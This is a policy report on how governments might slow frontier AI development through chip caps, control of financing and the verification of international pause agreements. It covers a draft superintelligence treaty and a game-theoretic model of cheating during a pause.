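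| Yearly efficiency gain | Work done by a fixed stock after two years | Time to a tenfold rise, chips growing | Time to a tenfold rise, chips frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 times | 13 months | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 100 times | 8 months | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 3,600 times | 5 months | 7 months |

Stopping chip production completely nearly doubles the time at the lowest rate but adds little more than a month at the highest. If g = 3, governments would have to remove two-thirds of the remaining chips every year to hold effective computing power steady.

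The table probably understates the effect of a freeze, since researchers need chips to discover and test better methods. If they had to share a fixed stock with customers, efficiency would improve more slowly. Chips also wear out. But under a freeze on the total, a developer could still move chips from customers to training. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts growth in all AI computing capacity at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The biggest training runs have therefore been taking a growing share of the world's chips, or using them for longer.

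The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. But measuring only processing power can miss improvements in other parts of the chip. Li finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when processing power grew 2.6-fold. A cap on total processing performance (TPP) would not have limited the extra growth. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) faced this problem with Nvidia's H20 chip, and its January 2026 rule limits memory speed as well as processing performance.

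The cost of running a model at a given level of performance has also been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips and competition, so it doesn't measure g directly, but it suggests that a cap loosens faster for people who run existing models than for those who train new ones.

### A sudden speed-up at OpenAI

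Efficiency can also improve in bursts. This shows in pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before any post-training. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

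A chip cap would have prevented this speed-up only to the extent that more chips caused it. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that they caused much of it. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem it could apply two years of ordinary research and a backlog of computing power all at once, which would make the speed-up partly a one-off. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment from METR that better use of compute seems to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. One company's results over less than a year are not enough to determine which explanation is right. If efficiency was the main cause, a cap that looked adequate in January 2026 could have been far too loose by November.

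Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies limit how far they lower their models' pretraining loss, and go past each limit only when they are better able to understand and monitor their models. Loss falls whether the improvement comes from more chips or better algorithms, so more efficient algorithms would not weaken this limit as they weaken a cap on chips. In reply, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but warned of drawbacks. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could rely more on reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards a model for good results, or use the time to find better training methods. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capabilities and GPT-4o scored 127.

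A government would also find loss harder to check than chips. Customs officers can count shipments and satellites can photograph data centres, but only the developer can measure its model's loss, and OpenAI used private code to do so. Inspectors would probably still want to know how many chips a company had, if only to judge whether its reported loss was believable.

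## Can governments slow AI by controlling the supply of money?

Money pays for chips and for the researchers who improve algorithms, so a shortage would slow work on both. Investors could cause a shortage by losing interest, and governments could cause one by making borrowing more expensive. People who consider AI unstoppable reply that a government that thinks AI is vital would provide the money itself. Its ability to do so depends on how much AI costs and who pays for it now.

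### Who pays for frontier AI?

A few American companies pay for most AI development. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the 2026 capital spending plans of five of them. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, up to $88 billion. The total of up to $828 billion includes some warehouses and rockets but leaves out Oracle and many smaller builders of data centres. The first four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

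Until recently these companies could cover such spending with cash from their operations. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in the third quarter of 2026 four of the five, all except Microsoft, spent more on capital investment than they earned from their operations.

Borrowing has grown quickly as a result. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found that borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, about five times the total for 2023, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Seven large companies had also made more than $3 trillion of commitments, such as future rent and guarantees, that do not appear as debt in their accounts. Some of those guarantees may never cost anything, so adding the two figures would be misleading. Amazon is now the world's fourth-largest bond issuer, behind Germany,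 the European Union and Italy, according to *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* (董, 2026), which summarizes Bloomberg data.

Companies without such large businesses behind them sell shares. Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI raised $122 billion in a funding round that closed in March 2026, mostly from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Amazon and Nvidia also supply OpenAI with computing power and chips, so some of their investment returns to them as sales. The Bank of England has warned that this kind of circular financing can hide who bears the risk, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

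Gulf states invest in AI through state-owned funds. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, was one of the first backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to the data company Global SWF, state-owned investors worldwide put $66 billion into AI and digital technology in 2025, including about $13 billion from Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi fund.

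Governments pay for very little AI development directly. Scharre estimates that AI takes up about 1 percent of the US defence budget. That would be roughly $10 billion a year, a little over 1 percent of what the five companies plan to spend. Chinese companies also rely heavily on their own money but have less of it. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, roughly what Amazon now spends in three months.

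### How governments steer money towards AI

The US government has several ways to support AI companies and their suppliers:

- **Contracts.** In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.
- **Subsidies.** The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories, as well as a tax credit that now covers 35 percent of the cost of building one.
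- **Tax rules.** Since 2025 companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment, including AI chips, in the year they start using it.
- **Loans.** In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent $1 billion towards restarting a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy.
- **Ownership.** In August 2025 the government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised.

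The government might also take stakes in AI companies. In June 2026 President Trump said of a public share in them that "it would be a beautiful thing" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half, but neither plan had a legal mechanism, according to Stan (2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Altman then reportedly suggested that each leading company give the government 5 percent (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). When asked in the autumn about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump said "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). A large stake would give the government votes it could use to slow a company down, but the government would also have a financial reason not to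 use them that way.

China's government relies more on investment funds and banks. Central and local governments set up "guidance funds", which put public money into favoured industries and try to attract private investors. The national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its third round in 2024, a third of it from six large state banks. In January 2025 the Bank of China, one of the six, promised 1 trillion yuan of financial support for AI and related industries over five years. These large sums are spread over several years and many companies, and much of the support is in loans.

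### Could a state simply create the money?

A government that issues its own currency can always pay its bills in that currency. If investors refused to buy its bonds, its central bank could create money and buy them instead. Financial markets may therefore be unable to force Washington or Beijing to stop funding AI.

AI developers need chips, electricity and engineers, which a government cannot produce by creating money. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. It had the money but could not spend it. Extra government money would mostly have gone to outbidding other customers for the same buildings and equipment, raising prices.

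Given time, a government can pay for more factories and train more engineers, but this does not always work. Wuhan Hongxin, a Chinese chipmaker backed by a local government, planned to invest 128 billion yuan but shut down in 2021 without making any commercial chips. Export controls also stop China from buying all the AI chips it wants from abroad, even though it holds more than $3 trillion in foreign currency, enough to pay for them.

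The AI boom may already be raising borrowing costs for everyone. 董 reports that some data-centre developers pay 7.2 percent on bonds that rating agencies consider fairly safe, and that yields on some US government bonds have reached their highest level since 2002. Oil prices and government deficits also helped push yields up. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) links AI companies' borrowing to weaker demand for US government bonds. A government that borrowed heavily to sustain AI development would raise borrowing costs further.

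American law also separates the power to create money from the power to spend it. Under the Constitution, the Treasury can spend only what Congress has approved. The Federal Reserve creates money and sets interest rates without taking orders from the president, so that politicians cannot finance their promises by causing inflation. It can buy government bonds from investors but not directly from the Treasury, and since 2010 Congress has barred it from using its emergency lending powers to rescue a single company. If Congress approved a huge AI programme and prices rose, the Federal Reserve would probably raise interest rates, making it harder for private companies to borrow for AI.

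Governments can overcome these barriers in an emergency. From 1942 to 1951 the Federal Reserve held down interest rates on government bonds, at first to help pay for the Second World War. But the government also had to free up labour and materials. It stopped the production of civilian cars in February 1942 so that factories could make weapons, and it rationed food and petrol. The US government could do something similar for AI, but it would have to ask Americans to give up electricity or other goods to build more data centres, which many of them already oppose.

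China has fewer legal barriers. Its central bank answers to the State Council, and the Communist Party effectively decides what the legislature approves. The central bank cannot legally lend directly to the government, but officials can press state banks to lend to favoured companies and accept the losses. These loans would keep a Chinese AI company in business but would not enable it to buy a Dutch lithography machine.

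### What would it cost a government to take over?

Suppose private investment stopped and the US government decided to replace it. The United States produces goods and services worth roughly $32 trillion a year and, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, spends about $1 trillion on defence.

| | Cost per year | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| The five companies' planned investment in 2026 | up to $828 billion | 2.6% |
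| US defence spending | about $1,000 billion | 3.1% |
| Half of the five companies' investment | $414 billion | 1.3% |
| A state project adding 2 gigawatts of data centres a year | about $100 billion | 0.3% |

To replace all of it, Congress would have to find a sum equal to 83 percent of the defence budget every year. The country could afford this in principle, since it spent more than a third of its output on the Second World War. But it would need large tax rises, spending cuts or borrowing, when a market crash would probably have reduced tax revenue.

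The government could keep frontier development going for much less, because it would not need most data centres. In a letter to the White House, OpenAI (2025) put the cost of 10 gigawatts of data centres at $500 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, a tenth of the defence budget would add nearly two sites the size of Amazon's in New Carlisle each year. As a share of national output, that spending would be close to the Manhattan Project's in its most expensive year. It might cost even less after a crash, since bankrupt owners would be selling chips and buildings cheaply.

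A collapse of private investment would therefore slow the spread of AI more than a determined government's own frontier programme. Progress would probably still be slower than today, because fewer companies would pay for experiments and fewer new chips would arrive.

### The 2025 argument over a backstop

OpenAI raised the possibility of government help long before any crash. On 5 November 2025, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", as quoted by Tangermann in *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*. With a backstop, taxpayers would repay the lenders if OpenAI could not. Friar said this would lower the company's interest costs and let it borrow more against the same assets, according to Storyboard18. She also said the government saw AI as a national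 strategic asset.

She retracted the remark that night, writing that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" (Quartz, *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that there would be no federal bailout for AI and that if one company failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres, adding that "if we get it wrong, that's on us" (Tom's Hardware, 2025, *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements*).

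But OpenAI had already asked for other help. On 27 October it urged the White House to extend the 35 percent chip-factory tax credit to AI data centres, servers and parts for the electricity grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). It also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees, which Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), described as a way to prop up the company's own data centres. Tom's Hardware describes them as help for manufacturers of grid equipment. Supporting either OpenAI or the manufacturers would make data centres cheaper to build, but only a guarantee for OpenAI itself would make taxpayers liable for its debts.

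Warren pointed out that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025. She suspected the company of trying to become so entangled with the economy that the government would have to save it.

### Would national security justify a rescue?

The argument for a rescue is that a crash could end the United States' lead over China. The best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, and Chinese state banks could keep lending while American companies laid off researchers and cancelled data centres. A crash could also spread to the largest American banks, which have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and related borrowers, according to the Federal Reserve report.

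One precedent is from 1971, when Congress guaranteed $250 million of loans to Lockheed, a major weapons maker that was close to bankruptcy because of a civilian airliner. The Senate approved the guarantee by a single vote, a few months after voting to stop funding a different, supersonic airliner. Lockheed survived, and the government did not have to repay the loans.

The argument against a rescue is that a failed developer's chips, models and data centres would go to new owners, and many of its engineers would find jobs with competitors. The government could stop Chinese buyers from getting any of these assets. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) makes the related argument that technology companies fail routinely and do not resemble banks.

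After the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, to which the Federal Reserve has compared the AI boom, Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002. It had laid a worldwide network of fibre-optic cables. A Hong Kong company agreed to buy part of the business but withdrew the next year after American security officials objected. A Singaporean company then bought control for $250 million, a tiny fraction of what the network had cost. Investors lost billions, but the United States still had a working network.

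AI chips lose their value much faster than cables, so a long bankruptcy could waste much of what a failed company owned. This is a reason for the government to arrange a quick sale or keep a data centre running, but not to protect shareholders and lenders from losses.

An open rescue would also be unpopular. In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (November 2026), the Revolving Door Project urged Democrats to reject one under any circumstances. On the right, Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* (2026) compared the idea to the 2008 bank rescues, which had helped give rise to the Tea Party movement. But a government could help less openly, with tax credits, military orders or easier permits. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) argue in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that Congress was already considering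 such help.

### Two times governments stopped paying for AI

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, to review AI research. In his report, published the following year, he saw value in practical automation and in computer models of the brain but dismissed most work on general-purpose robots. One of his main objections was that methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones because of the "combinatorial explosion" in the number of possibilities. For example, a program that chooses among ten actions at each step has 100,000 possible plans for five steps, but 100 billion billion for twenty.

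The council cut its support, and AI research in Britain shrank to a few universities. Robotics work ended at Edinburgh, where researchers had built a robot that could assemble a toy car from a pile of parts. Those researchers had also been quarrelling among themselves, so Lighthill's report was not the only cause. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million. Britain started it because Japan had announced a "fifth-generation" project to build computers that could reason.

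The Japanese project also alarmed the Pentagon. In 1983 its research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. It was supposed to produce a self-driving military vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help plan naval battles. In 1987 Jack Schwartz took over the agency's computing office and cut AI funding sharply, because he doubted that the methods of the time would succeed. DARPA soon gave up on the vehicle, which could be confused by shadows, and turned to faster computers.

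The Japanese project was still running when Schwartz made his cuts, so rivalry was not enough to sustain American funding for a technology that had disappointed its backers. Japan's project ended in 1992 with little commercial success, so the United States lost little by cutting back.

These cases are weaker evidence about frontier AI today. British and American AI researchers then depended heavily on government money, so one official could do enormous damage to the field. Companies now fund the research, and their models already find security flaws and write software. Japan was also an ally that threatened American sales but not territory. Alvey also shows how quickly a government can resume funding when it thinks a rival is getting ahead.

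### Could governments use money to slow AI on purpose?

Bank regulators could make banks hold more capital against loans for data centres, which would make those loans more expensive. If this added 2 percentage points to the interest on $680 billion of debt, borrowers would pay about $14 billion more a year, less than 2 percent of the five companies' planned investment. The richest companies would probably carry on, but some developers already paying 7.2 percent interest might have to stop. Insurers and private funds hold much of the riskier debt, so a rule for banks alone would push more borrowers towards them.

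A tax on AI chips would affect even companies that do not need to borrow. If the tax were 30 percent and companies did not increase their budgets, they would get 23 percent fewer chips. The world's computing power is growing 2.6-fold a year, so a reduction of that size would delay its growth by only about three months. The delay would not keep growing unless the tax went up.

Ending the immediate deduction for equipment would do even less. A company that bought $100 billion of chips would still save $21 billion in tax, but over five years instead of one. At an interest rate of 7 percent, the wait would cost it about $2.6 billion.

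Governments buy too little AI to control the pace of development through procurement, though they could refuse to buy models that had not passed independent safety tests. In early 2026 the Pentagon instead used its buying power to weaken a company's limits on military use. It cut off Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

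All these tools are imprecise because they raise the cost of serving customers as well as the cost of training better models. A company short of money might also cut safety research first, since it brings in no revenue. If only one country used these tools, investors could build elsewhere, and Gulf funds would readily help finance this. A rule on how companies divide their compute, like those the AI Futures Project describes, would target frontier development more directly.

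The people who might support financial limits also want different things. Advocates of a slowdown want more time for safety work, Warren wants to protect taxpayers, and financial regulators want to prevent a crash. Michelle Bowman, who oversees bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, has warned that disappointing AI returns could cause a large fall in share prices, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). If AI became very profitable, regulators would have less reason to restrain lending just as the technology was advancing fastest.

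Many governments could jointly promise never to rescue AI companies. Lenders who believed the promise would charge more for the risk, which would slow the boom a little without a new tax. But the more often officials describe AI as a race their country has to win, the less likely lenders are to believe the promise.

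## Could each side check that the other had slowed down?

In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. A rival could hardly check compliance, since a software update may be enough to let a weapon fire without a human order. Frontier training is easier to observe because it takes thousands of chips. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), argues that the political prospects of an AI agreement can depend on how well states can check compliance.

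### What would inspectors have to find out?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from a system in which the owners of large groups of chips declare what they have and what they use it for. Inspectors then have to check four things:

- The chips really did the work that their owner declared.
- That work complied with the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large job.
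- The owner has no large group of chips that it failed to declare.

A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of spotting a false record but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, it would do better to hide a data centre than to falsify its records.

The difficulty of checking also depends on the kind of slowdown. If an agreement required both sides to switch off some of their chips, inspectors would only need to know whether those chips were running. To check a ban on large training runs, they would have to distinguish training from serving customers. The AI Futures Project's proposed limit on the share of compute that goes to capability research would be harder still to check, because inspectors would need to examine each experiment closely enough to tell whether it was meant to make models safer or more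 capable.

### The main methods

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent ways of checking, so that a state that cheated would have to evade all of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) review many of the same methods. The table combines their judgements.

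| Method | What it can show | How ready it is | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | Who owns which chips, and where | Possible now for new chips, harder for old ones | The size and location of a country's computing power |
| Site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Ready | Equipment, layout and security |
| Satellite and electricity data | Where the largest data centres are | Ready for large sites | Little that spies could not already learn |
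| Devices on the chip | Its location, and possibly everything it ran | Secure versions need years | Models, code and data, unless the design hides them |
| Devices on the network | What passes between chips | Early designs | Much the same |
| Workload records | Whether the chips did the declared work | Needs research and computers that both sides trust | Models, code and data |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any kind of violation, including secret research | Ready, but of unknown reliability | Whatever the staff know |

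Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Only a few factories make the chips, but several smaller sites can train one model together, and a search for one enormous building might miss them. Inspectors would visit each declared site, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none left. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes such visits as possible today, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring by themselves.

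Registration works less well for chips that smugglers moved before it began. It also has to leave some chips out. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which reviews ways to enforce limits on computing hardware, leaves consumer graphics chips to later research. Disclosing the locations of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

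Satellites and electricity records are most useful for finding big sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. According to the paper, it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

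Some checks could be built into the chips. Servers in known places could estimate a chip's location by timing its replies, because a reply cannot travel faster than light. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software, which could log what the chip does. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed test without the owner revealing the model or the tester revealing the questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic.

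Baker and colleagues expect current versions of these on-chip security features to be hackable. China would also have to trust features that an American company designed, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. The Berkeley institute's draft cites an estimate that good on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop, even if they only had to work against a state that feared being caught. A year after that estimate, the institute's researchers knew of no significant progress.

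Inspectors could attach devices to existing chips instead. One kind copies the data passing between chips so inspectors can compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes such a device but gives only a schematic design. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside the chip, in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

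A simpler idea is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still serve customers, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would not need to see any code, and existing equipment would need only minor changes. Better methods of training across distant sites would make this limit less effective.

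Chip owners could also keep records of every job. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the jobs on a small cluster that both sides trusted and check whether the results matched. Power sensors would roughly measure the chips' total work. If the records accounted for nearly all of it, too little would be left over for a forbidden run. Nobody has yet built a cluster that both Washington and Beijing would trust with their best models.

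Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology and can reveal things that sensors can't, such as plans. Baker and colleagues say the success of these methods depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The Soviet Union hid the size of its germ weapons programme until a defector revealed it, which is a discouraging precedent.

### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

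The Berkeley institute's draft, published in November 2025, sets limits in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations a training run uses. It would ban training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or training an older model further with more than 10^23. Anyone who wanted to use more than 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check the code and data and allow only methods on an approved list.

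Some models had already exceeded the 10^24 limit. DeepSeek's V3, for example, used about three times that much computation. The institute's researchers, who call their numbers guesses, chose a low limit because nobody can predict which model will be dangerous, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same computation.

Within 120 days, each country would have to bring every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Companies could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. If inspectors could not tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

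Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations, so a small undeclared group would not be much use for illegal training. A large declared site is a bigger problem. Suppose 100,000 H100s run for 90 days and inspectors can account for 99 percent of their work. At the speed the draft assumes, the unaccounted 1 percent would be enough for more than seven training runs at the legal limit. If the limit were a hundred times higher, that 1 percent would be enough for less than a tenth of one run. The draft's low limit is safer if it holds, but it requires much more accurate accounting. Slow connections between chips would help, because a cheater could not easily combine the unaccounted capacity.

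### Limits on research, and what happens to cheats

The draft would also restrict research. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years inspectors would have to watch any group of more than one or two chips to keep the same level of control. The draft would therefore ban work on better general-purpose training methods and on more efficient AI chips, while allowing research on particular uses such as medicine. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. The institute estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the people critical to frontier models number in the hundreds.

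Restrictions on research may be the hardest part to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a country could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then use the results in a larger, monitored one. It suggests that inspectors review permitted training for unfamiliar methods, which could be evidence of secret research. These reviews would catch a country when it tried to use a discovery in monitored training, but not if it saved its discoveries until it left the treaty. The institute's researchers also worry that a few people could develop a new approach to AI on ordinary computers.

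A government that suspected a violation could demand an explanation within five days. It could also ask for a "challenge inspection", with access to the site within 24 hours. But an Executive Council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look very suspicious, but it would not give the other side evidence of a violation.

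If there was credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, any member of the treaty could take "protective actions". These would normally begin with sanctions and could go as far as sabotage or air strikes on data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government that believed it had to leave to survive would have little reason to do this. The institute's researchers acknowledge the problem and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions in order to have nuclear weapons.

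The researchers also worry that inspections could leak secrets, that governments could abuse the monitoring, and that the United States would give up its lead. Because the draft treaty lets countries keep their chips, a country that broke it could resume development quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them would give the world perhaps a decade or more to respond, but people would lose the use of existing AI. The researchers accept that leaders might one day have to choose between risking a rival's secret project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

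Another of their assumptions is out of date. In August 2025 they thought that running existing models could do little to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Now that models do part of AI research, an inspector who sees a data centre running only an old model would also have to know what the model was working on.

### How long would the other side have to respond?

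Detecting a violation is useful only if there is still time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much time a country would have and how that time would change during a pause. One plan Gan has in mind is the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which the United States and China pause for five years from 2035.

In the model, a follower starts six months behind a leader. The follower progresses through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, or learning from the leader's work. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the capability gap G each month, so the follower's total speed is a + δG. In Gan's example, diffusion provides 81 percent of the follower's progress at first.

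If research speed is constant, the follower needs ln(1 + u)/δ months to catch a leader that has stopped, where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. When u is 4, catching up takes twice the original lead, because the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer and so slows down.

Suppose both countries agree to pause for 36 months. They stop making their models more capable but continue safety research, so the leader stays equally far ahead of the follower. Their computing power still doubles every six months, so if the follower secretly resumes development, it can use all the chips it has gained since the pause began. It would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. The leader would have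 that long to respond, minus the time it needs to restart its own programme.

Gan then asks whether monitoring can deter cheating on terms both countries will accept. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and isn't caught in time, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other cheats. A country that is caught in time ends up in a race and gets 1. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent.

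If monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of catching it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32 percent, m must be about 0.383/w. Each country pays 27m for monitoring:

| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of pausing after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
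| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Both countries would rather race once pausing is worth less than 1. This happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the window falls below 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would want to pay for the inspections.

Gan considers two separate ways to make the agreement last longer. In the first, the follower promises to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify this too. This makes the pause safer and so more valuable, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. In the second, monitoring costs half as much, with no promise about safety research, and cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, too little of the 36-month pause remains for a cheating follower to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule, so the model no longer applies.

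### Where the dates come from

Small changes to the example move the dates a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
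| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Never |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and says that some of the values behind them are not based on evidence, so the dates are not forecasts. The more useful result is that a visible lead can stay the same while the time to respond gets shorter.

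China may be closer to the United States than the follower is to the leader in Gan's example. Gan's follower does its own research about 13 percent as fast as the leader would at the same level of capability. China has about a seventh of America's computing power, and in Gan's formula research speed rises with the square root of compute, so China's figure would be about 38 percent. Gan's two nearest cases, at 27 and 42 percent, end at 8 and 2.5 months. National totals are only a rough guide to what one project could use, but based on them, 18.9 months looks optimistic.

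The model also assumes that cheating succeeds as soon as the follower overtakes the frozen leader. In the example, a leader that never noticed the cheating and restarted on schedule would still, in month 39.6, be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Cheating is decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance in a war. If only finishing first matters, the follower in this example would gain little by cheating, and the agreement would be easier to keep.

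Gan's payoffs imply a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the rest of the model uses a scenario in which the chance is 80 percent. At 80 percent, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race, even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart is not believable. Safety research gradually makes racing less dangerous, and the agreement is workable from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If racing carries only a 28 percent risk, the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts a few days.

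A 32 percent chance of detection may also be too low for real governments. A country that cheated would lose on average, but it would still escape detection 68 percent of the time. Cutting that figure to 10 percent at the start of the pause would require each country to spend more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and the cost of monitoring leaves out the risk that inspections might reveal military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

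The response window in Gan's model shrinks because both countries are assumed to keep adding chips, but whether they do depends partly on policy. The Berkeley institute's draft would allow the Executive Council to limit how many AI chips factories make. If computing power stopped growing, the window would not shrink. A pause on training would therefore last longer if it came with a limit on chip production.

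### What could governments check today?

Governments could already find most of the largest data centres, count the chips inside and confirm that particular machines were off. They could also interview staff and protect whistleblowers. These methods would be enough to check a crude agreement, such as one to shut down part of each country's largest sites or to open no new ones above a certain size. Such an agreement would slow customers' use of AI as well as research.

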